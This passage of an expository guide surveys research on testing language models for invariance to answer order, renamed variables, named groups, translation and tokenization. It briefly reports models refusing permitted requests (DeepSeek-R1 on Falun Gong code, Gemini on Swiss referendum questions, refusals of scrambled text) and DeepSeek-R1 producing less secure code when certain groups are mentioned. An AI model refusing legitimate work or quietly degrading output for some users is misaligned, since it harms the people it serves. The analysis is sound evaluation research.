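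The position of evidence can affect accuracy in short prompts too. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), Ok and Lee compared placing a passage before the question and its options with placing it after them. Accuracy was more than 14 points higher when the passage came first. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so when the options come first, the model processes them without information from the passage. For this reason, Ok and colleagues put the passage first in their later option-order tests. A thorough test of evidence order should therefore move the question as well as the documents.

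### Judges that compare two answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge, showing it two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Swapping the order of the answers should not change the winner. In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge and could make the much smaller Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order of the answers.

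The problem persists, as the 55.4% reversal rate in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows. Ok and colleagues note that audits by Wang's group and by Lin Shi and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), both found more reversals when the answers were close in quality. A judge may therefore pass the test on obviously unequal answers but fail it on close comparisons, where developers most need a judge. Shi's group also found that the favoured position can change with the task.

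Order can also affect a judge that grades one answer at a time. Its instructions may list what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the list can run in any order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used ten balanced orders, so that a judge without position bias would choose each place in the list about 20% of the time. Several judges chose some places more often than others, and they did not all favour the same ones.

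When a judge compares two answers, a tester should report how often swapping their order changes the verdict and which position benefits. Suppose a judge sees answers from systems X and Y to 100 questions, in both orders. It prefers X both times on 45 questions and Y both times on 25. On another 24 it prefers whichever answer comes first, and on the remaining 6 it prefers whichever comes second. X wins 69 comparisons if its answers always come first, but only 51 if they always come second.

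## Renaming variables, identifiers and people

Renaming variables doesn't change the solution to a mathematics problem, just as it doesn't change what a program does. A problem about a cylinder of radius r and height h has the same solution if the letters become p and q, so renaming is a good test of whether a model follows the structure of a problem or depends on its familiar appearance.

### Putnam problems under new names

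Hao and colleagues ran this test on PutnamGAP, a benchmark they built from 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They made four renamed versions and one rewritten version of each problem. One problem from 1938 concerns a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height. It asks which shape has the greatest volume for a given surface area. The renames change the formula for the volume like this:

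| Type of name | Formula for the volume |
|---|---|
| Original | V = (5/3)π · r² · h |
| Descriptive | volume = (5/3)π · radius² · altitude |
| Unrelated | calendar = (5/3)π · monument² · daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea = (5/3)π · perimeterlength² · depthvalue |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza = (5/3)π · qzxwvtnp² · yrklsfhd |

This example doesn't test renaming, because the question is entirely in words and the symbols appear only in the stored solution. All four "renamed" questions are identical to the original, so if a model solves one and misses another, the cause must be chance or the grading. Problems like this could serve as a built-in control for variation between runs, but Hao and colleagues do not report them separately.

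The rewritten version has one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and counts the cylinder's exposed base as part of the surface. The best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to about 1.55. The same plan works: write down the area and volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and convert the result to a ratio.

Only the renames are a strict symmetry test. They leave the question and its answer unchanged, whereas a rewrite changes the answer, and no rule connects the new answer to the original one. A model may solve the original and miss the rewrite simply because the rewrite is harder. Hao and colleagues had another language model compare the difficulty of all 1,051 pairs without seeing any test results. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as about equal.

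Eighteen models tried each version once, and a language model graded their solutions. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models, and the last row gives the median fall for all 18.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
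| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 42.6% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Median fall (points) | | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

The medians come from the paper's results for each model. Its main text gives smaller medians of 10.3 points for the rewrites and 2.1 points for the most harmful kind of rename.

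The drop in scores from renaming is small but probably real. Garbled names lowered the scores of all 18 models, and unrelated names lowered 17. These results are not independent, because every model answered the same problems. But garbled names also lowered one model's accuracy on a separate set of algebra word problems, from 93.6% to 89.3%. On that set, 35 answers changed from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right (p = 0.002).

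Harder questions probably explain much of the larger fall on the rewrites. Over the whole set, the models lost about a third of their original accuracy, but on the 537 pairs rated equally difficult they lost about a sixth, falling from 21.5% to 18.1% on average. That 3.4-point drop is still larger than the drop from any kind of rename (at most 2.0 points), so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

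### A 40% loss beside a three-point fall

The median capability-loss rate under renaming was 40%, while accuracy fell by about three points. Both figures can hold if models also solve some renamed problems that they missed in the original form. For example, a model that solves 300 of the 1,051 original problems and has a 40% loss rate misses 120 of those 300 after the renaming. If its accuracy falls by only three points, or about 32 problems, it must also solve about 88 renamed problems that it missed before.

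Meaningless names probably did not make 88 problems easier. Each model attempted each version once, so the 40% also includes the chance losses and the selection effect described earlier. Hao and colleagues ran one model three times, but only on the originals and rewrites, so the share due to chance is unknown.

The capability-loss rate under renaming also depended on the type of problem, averaging 40% for proofs and 24% for calculations across all models. The graders had to fail a proof for any gap, so one careless step could turn a success into a failure. Claude Opus 4 gave very short answers to 63% of the problems that it solved originally but missed with misleading names, so some losses apparently came from not attempting a full solution rather than from faulty reasoning.

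### Can the start of a solution rescue a failure?

Hao and colleagues asked four models to retry problems that the models had solved in the original form but missed in a changed form. The models tried again either with no help, with the opening of an expert's solution, or with the opening of their own earlier correct solution, rewritten with the new names. Both openings stopped at or before the first equation. The table shows how many of the failures the models then solved.

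| Version the model had missed | No help | Own opening | Expert opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| Unrelated names | 22.8% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Misleading names | 24.8% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Garbled names | 23.6% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Rewrite | 15.8% | not tested | 23.3% |

About a quarter of the rename failures disappeared when the models tried again, which supports the view that chance caused many of them. The expert opening helped further. Of the 409 rename failures, the models solved 90 only with the opening and 28 only without it (p < 0.001). Of the 116 rewrite failures, they solved 15 only with the opening and 6 only without it (p = 0.08).

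Hao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of failure differ, because the expert opening repairs many rename failures but few rewrite failures. The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks. The net gain was about 15 percentage points for renames and 8 for rewrites, and a rough calculation from the published counts gives p ≈ 0.1 for the gap. The rewrite result may have missed significance partly because it rests on about a quarter as many cases as the rename result.

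The rescue also does not show that the names caused the failures, since the start of an expert's solution would help with many hard problems whatever their symbols. Giving models expert openings for original problems they had missed would test this. The model's own opening, which already used the new names, did not help significantly. The code that substituted the names was also faulty. In one problem with a variable called a, it replaced the English article "a" as well, producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

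The paper's appendix also tests a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 of the problems. Its accuracy dropped by 3.5 points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated ones, 8.1 with misleading ones, 11.8 with garbled ones and 23.7 on the rewrites. These drops are larger than the medians for the 18 earlier models, but each is based on only 76 to 87 pairs, because some requests did not produce a usable answer or grade. After Holm's correction for five tests, only the drop on the rewrites remains significant.

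### Changed numbers and scrambled text

Scores fall much more on some other mathematical benchmarks, and hardly at all on others. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) changes the numbers in contest problems. One problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. If each 1 is replaced with a, the area becomes 8a², so the answer is 32 when a = 2. The test is valid because the answer changes in a known way, although some numbers may make the arithmetic harder.

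When problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competition were given new numbers, the average accuracy of six models with 7 billion parameters fell by about 15%. The share of problems they solved in every version, with up to five versions of each, was on average 47.9% lower than their accuracy on the originals. That share would be lower even if the new numbers made no difference. One of the models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, scored 73.9% on the originals and 72.0% on average with new numbers, but solved every version of only 57.0% of the problems.

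The choice of metric does not explain every loss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.7%. The original problems may have been in its training data, as Yao and colleagues suspect of such models, or the new numbers may have been harder for it. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved all the originals and every version of 96.4% of the problems.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag. None simply renames variables. The closest wraps terms in meaningless notation, so that "3(p)" stands for p. Another replaces words with their opposites, so that "most" means "least". The prompt defines each substitution.

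Across all 13 changes, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 47% and 53% for two openly available models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, mostly on changes that rearranged words or characters. Substituting terms had a relatively small effect on all the models. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but Golikov and colleagues attribute this to refusals, possibly because its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack. Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal is still a failure for the user but does not show that the model cannot do the mathematics.

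These results mostly agree that renaming lowers strong models' scores only a little on average. The large drops occur when the problem itself changes, when a model must succeed on every version, or when weaker models fail to decode scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues averaged 8 to 16 attempts at each problem and checked only the final answer, while PutnamGAP used a single attempt and mostly asked for proofs, so its results are more subject to chance. The two benchmarks also tested different generations of models, and neither shows that every strong model would handle unexplained renames of hard proofs equally well.

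### Names in code

The names built into a programming language have expected meanings, unlike those a programmer chooses. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), an early test, swapped two of these built-in names in Python. Normally `len` gives the length of a list and `print` displays text. After the line `len, print = print, len`, each does the other's job, so a correct program must call `print` to measure a list. The test compared a continuation that respected the swap with one that ignored it, and larger models did worse.

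Newer models still struggle when familiar words take on new meanings. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether models could predict the number a program returns when it finishes. Swapping the language's keywords lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points on programs written by people, and obscuring the keywords lowered it by 32. In one setting, the accuracy of Ministral 3 14B, a small model, fell from 90% to 32%. This test is harder than renaming a variable because the model has to apply new rules to the whole language.

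In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) kept the language unchanged and renamed only the identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables, functions and classes. They asked four models to predict the output of 96 complex solutions to programming contest problems, with five attempts at each. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Original | Numbered names (`var1`) | Look-alike characters | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
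|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Names made of look-alike characters were the most harmful for all four models. Much of that loss may come from the difficulty of telling the names apart, which would slow a human reader too. Misleading names did much less harm, and hardly any to GPT-4o, though they should have done the most if the models relied mainly on what the names meant.

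No type of name does the most harm in every test. Misleading and garbled names did about equal harm in PutnamGAP, while obscured keywords were harder than swapped ones in the exit-code test. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work on small code models in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. A tester should therefore use several types and report the results for each separately.

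Familiar names may also help a model recall an answer it has seen. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, then counted how often the models gave the old output. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9 times on the contest programs with their original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 3 times with misleading ones. The counts are small, but they fit this explanation.

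In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether such cues inflate benchmark scores. They tested coding agents, which search a project's files, edit them and run tests, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from popular public projects. They rewrote the problem descriptions and the code near each fault, renamed files and identifiers, and reordered the code within files. The new names were consistent, so if `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, "Query" became "Ledger" elsewhere too.

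Together, these changes lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and renaming did more harm than any other single change. The agents also took more steps, and they spent more than 80% of the extra steps exploring the project. This could mean that the original names had helped the agents remember the projects, or that the new names made the projects harder to understand.

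To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to problems reported after the models' release. The agents still needed more steps, but their success rate stayed about the same. If the new names themselves had made the work much harder, success should have fallen here too. This suggests that familiarity had raised the scores on the older problems. In a separate check, each model recalled details missing from the prompt for more than 65% of the SWE-bench tasks.

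Renaming is a less strict test when the question is what a program is for, because the names are part of the evidence. When Le and colleagues hid the names in a program for the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and instead described the code line by line. On a set of classes with descriptive names, hiding the names lowered the score for its summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. A human reader might lose the same information, so the lower score does not prove that the model made an error.

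Wrong names can also remain in code after a model has finished working on it. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. Such code may run correctly but mislead the next person who reads it, so testing only its output would miss the problem.

### Irrelevant names, groups and places

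A tester can also change a detail about people that should not affect the answer. For example, an AI system asked to write a password checker should produce equally secure code whether the customer is a bank in Ohio or a charity in Taiwan. Whether a detail is relevant depends on the task. A patient's sex can change the likely diagnosis, and a company's location can change which privacy laws its software must follow.

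Personal names need particular care because one name can suggest a person's sex, ethnicity, age and social class at once, and some names are much rarer than others in training data. A tester should use many names for each group and include swaps within a group as a control. If replacing Emily with Anna changes as many decisions as replacing Emily with Fatima, the result is not evidence of ethnic bias. The paraphrase control in Yang and colleagues' study of medical questions served the same purpose.

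*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested the effect of naming different groups and places in code requests to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The test used 50 programming tasks, with instructions that said whom the code was for in 121 combinations of customer and political context. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times per task, for 250 responses per combination and 30,250 in total.

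Without any trigger words, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. That is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. It also reports that the code was significantly less secure after mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there.

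The Tibet comparison changes two things, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A better baseline would mention the same control system with no location or with a U.S. location. CrowdStrike's lists of customers and places include what is needed for this comparison, but its report does not give the rates.

The Tibet result could also be due to chance, despite the total of 30,250 responses. If the Tibet and baseline rates each come from 250 independent responses, a difference of 8.2 points has a p-value of about 0.03. Even if no term had an effect, about six of 120 comparisons with a baseline would have p-values below 0.05. Effects in the same direction for several politically related terms would be stronger evidence than the Tibet figure alone, but CrowdStrike does not publish the rate for each term or say how it corrected for multiple tests.

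A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable and agreed with a human in 91% of 85 cases. Random mistakes by the judge would usually make a real difference look smaller. But if the judge could see the trigger words in the code, it might have marked politically sensitive projects more harshly. Removing those words before judging would prevent this.

The refusals are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the openly available model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

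None of this shows that DeepSeek meant to harm anyone. CrowdStrike says it cannot determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an incident record based on earlier press reports, treats the flawed code as an actual harm but calls the intent speculative.

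The same test results could come from deliberate sabotage, from a side effect of political training, or from poor training data about these groups. Better controls could show whether political sensitivity matters, for example by comparing Tibet with equally remote regions, or Falun Gong with groups that are controversial elsewhere but not in China. Establishing intent would require evidence about what DeepSeek's developers did and why, because even a complete account of the model's internal workings would not reveal their purpose.

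## Asking the same question in another language

Translating a factual question changes almost every word, but the answer should stay the same. For example, "Where did Albert Einstein die?" has the same answer, Princeton, in English and in Persian. If a model gets this right in English and wrong in Persian, its score on an English benchmark overstates how well it will serve Persian speakers.

### How to run a translation test

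1. Translate the question, or have a native speaker write it afresh. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, had a Persian speaker write new test sentences, because machine translation tends to introduce errors of grammar and meaning.
2. Verify the translation. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, used xCOMET, a program that rates translations, and discarded questions that scored below 80 out of 100. Such a rating can miss a misspelled name or a word with two meanings, so someone who speaks both languages should also read a sample.
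3. Ask every version, with a rerun control in each language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, found that results on individual questions varied much more in languages with little training data.
4. Compare the answers by meaning. "Munich" and "München" are the same answer. Ki and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer in the same language, because a model acting as judge may be less reliable when the two texts are in different languages.

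A tester must also decide which parts to translate. If the model has to both read and write in the new language, a wrong answer could come from a weakness in either skill. The tester can isolate reading by translating only the passage and keeping the question and answer in English.

### Four sources of a gap

| Source of the gap | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| A poor translation | Ask speakers of both languages to read the questions that the model missed in only one of them |
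| Weak reading of the language | Supply a text that contains the answer and ask about it |
| Knowledge that the model has stored but cannot reach from this language | Check that the model reads the question well and can answer it in another language |
| A right answer that differs by place | Name the place in every version |

Suppose a model can answer a question about a Serbian monastery in Serbian but not in English. The translation may be at fault because it spells the monastery's name in a way that nobody uses. Or the spelling may be fine, but the model's training data covers the monastery only in Serbian, and the model does not connect the two names. Adding the Serbian name to the English question would help in both cases, so it would not show which one caused the failure. Someone who knows the monastery could say whether the English question was clear.

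### How much agreement chance produces

Raw agreement between languages can be high even when success in one has no bearing on success in the other. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Persian, and the two results are independent. The model is then right in both languages on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of questions and wrong in both on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so correctness matches on 74%.

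A tester should report the agreement beyond this level. If correctness actually matches on 84% of questions, the usual correction gives

(0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.38

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A perfect score is impossible here. Because the two accuracies differ by ten points, correctness can match on at most 90% of questions, which limits the corrected score to 0.62.

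Easy questions tend to be easy in every language, so agreement above chance does not prove shared knowledge. Two unrelated models, one tested in English and the other in Persian, would often succeed and fail on the same questions, so their agreement is a stricter baseline than chance.

Two answers can also match in correctness without being the same, because both can be wrong in different ways. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, sort pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. They measure how often the answers agree in each group under an old method, then use those rates and a new method's accuracy to predict agreement under the new method. Agreement was 6 points higher than predicted when the new method put every question through the same set of languages and took a majority vote.

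This extra agreement may be worth little to users. If the judging were perfect and each question had one right answer, two right answers would always agree, and a right answer would never agree with a wrong one. The extra 6 points could then come only from pairs of wrong answers. A vote over the same languages would produce the same mistake more often.

### Facts learned in another script

Bandarkar and colleagues tested five openly available reasoning models on two sets of questions about local facts, which probably appear in training data in only one or a few languages. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The factors held constant were the model, the difficulty of questions from each source language, and the model's score on a reading test in the language of the question.

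When the question was in a different script from the fact's original language, accuracy was 12 percentage points lower on one set and 13 on the other. Once the regression included script, sharing a language family, or even the same language, made no significant difference.

These are large drops for models that answered only about 20–30% of the first set correctly. But before the regression's adjustments, accuracy on the first set was only 6 to 7 points lower across scripts for the three models with published figures, so about half of the 12 points depends on those adjustments.

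To look for a cause, Bandarkar and colleagues started each model's reasoning with the name of the main person, place or thing in its original language. As a control, they used the same opening words without the name. Adding the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the others. For the larger Qwen3 model, this narrowed the gap from 6.6 points to 4.1. They also trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about *transliteration*, the way a name changes when people write it in another script. This helped modestly, mostly on questions that crossed scripts.

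Poor translation may still explain part of the gap. Rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so some questions may have been unclear. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that this could affect the regression, but argue that it does not affect the two experiments, which compare results on the same questions. This argument is weak for the first experiment, because adding the original name would also clear up an unclear question. Some of the 2.1 points may therefore reflect bad transliteration in the test.

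Accuracy can also differ between languages that share a script. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 openly available models 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French but 45% in Dutch. They did not adjust for how well each model reads Dutch, so this result does not contradict the regression.

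### Removing a subject from the Persian training data

It is hard to tell whether a fact has transferred from one language to another without knowing what the model was trained on in each. Oji and colleagues solved this by controlling the training data. They took a small model (572 million parameters) trained on English text and code, and trained it further on Persian text after removing every sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen subjects, such as Einstein. They then tested the model in both languages on 500 facts about these subjects. Each question had five possible answers, four of them plausible but wrong, such as other cities in the same region.

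| Training | Persian accuracy on facts the model got right in English | Persian accuracy on facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 59.7% | 32.1% |

The model trained only on English scored 26.0% overall in Persian, which serves as the baseline. After the filtered Persian training, accuracy on the comparison facts in the last column stayed near this baseline, while accuracy on the facts the model got right in English rose above it. Some knowledge had therefore transferred from English to Persian.

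The 39.9% overstates how much knowledge transferred, because it includes lucky guesses. If the model did no better than the English-only model's 27.5% on facts that didn't transfer, only about 17% transferred (17% + 0.83 × 27.5% ≈ 39.9%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the correct English answers were also guesses, with no knowledge behind them to transfer.

The smaller amount of Persian text does not explain the result. Removing the sentences that mentioned the subjects lowered overall Persian accuracy from 46.6% to 32.4%. When Oji and colleagues instead removed a similar number of sentences at random, keeping any that mentioned the subjects or the answers, accuracy stayed about the same, at 47.2%.

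Facts carried over to Persian more often when their subjects were common in the English data. Persian accuracy was near the floor for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in that data, and reached 46–51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million appearances. Showing the model the Persian names alone did not help. When the researchers replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the names, the 39.9% fell to 35.6%, although the repetitive sentences may have contributed to the drop.

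These results came from a small model and a single pair of languages with different scripts, so the percentages do not carry over to current large models. But Diskind and colleagues found signs of unreachable knowledge in larger models too. Reasoning in the language of the question before answering raised accuracy by 7 and 6 points on two sets of facts. When the models instead considered where the fact came from and then chose a language to reason in, accuracy rose by 16 and 15 points with the same amount of computation. The models received no new information, so they had probably stored many of these facts already.

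### When the model has the text in front of it

Stored knowledge matters much less when a model is given a text to read. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models 150 articles published by the Jehovah's Witnesses, who translate into many languages that have little other digital text. The models read each article in English, Portuguese and up to 16 other languages. The questions and answers stayed in English, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its wording matched a reference answer.

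The average score was 0.456 for English articles and 0.078 lower for the 16 other languages. All five models scored lower in the other languages. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.062) and largest for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.101), which a buyer comparing only English scores would have chosen because its English score was the highest.

Portuguese served as a control because it has plenty of digital text. It scored 0.061 below English, and the other languages scored about 0.016 below Portuguese on average. The 0.016 measures the added loss from using a less common language, but it leaves out the 0.061 gap that Portuguese speakers also face.

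But much of that 0.061 may come from the scoring. A model that reads the English article can copy phrases that also appear in the reference answer, while one that reads the Portuguese article has to translate and may choose different words that are equally correct. The gap was largest (0.242) on questions whose answer was a phrase from the text, and only 0.044 on questions about the article's purpose. Some of the loss does seem real. When people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read, they preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of 138 clear verdicts.

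In a few languages, giving the models the article hardly helped. Da Silva and Eicher asked four of the models 36 questions without any article, and the average score was 0.285. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 in English and 0.087 in Portuguese, but by only 0.006 in Fon, a West African language. Unlike in the tests of recall, a non-Latin script had no clear effect on the comprehension gap, but only three of the languages used such a script.

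Even a model that reads both languages well may answer differently depending on the language of the question if its sources disagree. Ki and colleagues gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They changed only the language of the question. When just one article contained the relevant fact, GPT-5.5 and the other closed models found it about equally often in either language.

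The researchers then planted a conflicting version of the fact in the English article. Models gave the other article's version an average of 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language. The facts were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not settle the conflict from memory. The effect remained when the researchers swapped the two versions between the articles. After the swap, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version in 76.5% of its answers to English questions and 20.4% of its answers to questions in other languages. In any language, a better answer would have mentioned that the articles disagreed.

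### Swiss votes in four languages

Switzerland publishes information about each national referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so a tester can use official texts in all four. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave language models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to vote Yes or No. He excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the main analysis because it refused to answer 98% of the German questions.

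GPT-5.4 cast the same vote in all four languages on 47 of the 48 referendums (97.9%). Mistral Large did so on 50.0%. The last column below gives the agreement we would expect if a model's votes in the four languages were independent of each other, which is the product of the four Yes rates plus the product of the four No rates.

| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes votes in German, French, Italian, Romansh | Agreement expected by chance |
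|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48%, 48%, 46%, 46% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45%, 52%, 51%, 46% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6%, 17%, 10%, 13% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17%, 19%, 38%, 82% | 9% |

Qwen and Grok look equally consistent, but Grok voted No on almost everything, which by itself would make most of its votes match.

Mistral's 50.0% probably overstates its consistency across languages. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and Barmettler dropped refusals from the comparison, so many of its votes had to match in only three languages. Its 82% Yes rate in Romansh is based on about 28 answers. Counting every refusal as a No would lower that rate to about 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

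Barmettler used a temperature of 0 and did not report repeated runs, but another of his comparisons serves as a partial control. When he gave the models longer extracts from the official texts, they kept the same vote on 81–96% of the referendums. Mistral and Llama (58.3%) were much less consistent across languages, so sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain all of their changes of vote.

Some of GPT-5.4's consistency may come from memorised results. Its votes in German matched the real result in 97.9% of the referendums, and a model that had memorised the results could repeat them in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in the match rate for referendums held after a model's release, but he gives figures for two models, each with only eight such referendums. Referendums that have not yet taken place would be a better test of judgement.

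A more charitable explanation is that the inconsistent models might be adapting to their audience, since French- and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently. Barmettler checked whether the models' votes differed between French and German on the same issues that divide the two groups, and found no significant link. With only 48 referendums, he could easily have missed a moderate one.

### When the answer should differ

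Suppose someone asks a model, "How much should I tip the waiter?" A good answer is about 20% for a restaurant in New York and usually nothing for one in Tokyo. If the model gives the first answer in English and the second in Japanese, a test that requires identical answers will wrongly count the difference as an error.

But the model may also have guessed the wrong city, because language is a rough guide to place. The English speaker could be a tourist in Tokyo. A better test is to name the city in the question and ask about both cities in both languages. The answer should change with the city but not with the language.

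Research on cultural questions gives mixed evidence on whether a prompt's language is a useful clue. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models prompted in English understated how much norms differ between societies. In 16 societies with translated surveys, prompting in the local language reduced this shortfall by 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

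*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to local culture, found almost the same average score with local-language prompts (47.48%) as with English ones (47.54%). Local-language prompts did better for Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, while English prompts did better for Turkey, Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. With only seven countries, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that translating a prompt will bring out local knowledge.

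The stakes are higher in medicine. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe two camps that rarely respond to each other in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. One holds that medical facts do not depend on language, so a patient who gets a different answer in Hindi than in English may be getting a worse one. Most multilingual medical benchmarks assume this, since they translate the questions and keep the original answer key.

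The other camp replies that the correct answer may differ from place to place. Doctors in the United States and in German-speaking countries use different tools to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. One tool uses about ten variables and the other more than fifty. Bui and colleagues also cite a study of a health chatbot for women in India that lost marks on a benchmark because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

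In a survey, 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States chose between the two positions. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country wanted answers to reflect the medical culture of the language. Doctors and other medical professionals were divided, with 57% choosing this position in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Researchers in language technology were divided too. Respondents had to choose one rule for all medical questions, so the survey could not show whether they would treat a drug's mechanism differently from a screening guideline.

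Much of the dispute would disappear if questions named the country. A German guideline is the right one for a patient in Germany who asks in Turkish, and a drug works the same way wherever the patient lives. Both camps could accept this, although they might still disagree about how to explain an illness to people with different beliefs about health. Questions that give no location are harder. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that stronger consistency is "not always desirable". Bui and colleagues found no study that measured whether patients do better with uniform answers or adapted ones. Until such a study exists, a model can ask where the patient lives or say which country's guideline it is using, and a tester can check that it does so in every language.

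## Splitting the same text into different tokens

A tester can change how a question is split into tokens without changing any of its characters. A *tokenizer*, the program that turns text into tokens, normally splits a given text in one way, called its *canonical tokenization*. Many other splits also use only tokens from the model's vocabulary and join to form the same text, so the question stays the same.

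### One canonical split and many others

Most language models use a tokenizer based on *byte-pair encoding*. Developers build its list of tokens from a large body of text:

1. Split the text into bytes. An English letter is one byte.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, and join it into a new token wherever it occurs.
3. Repeat until the list of tokens reaches the planned size.

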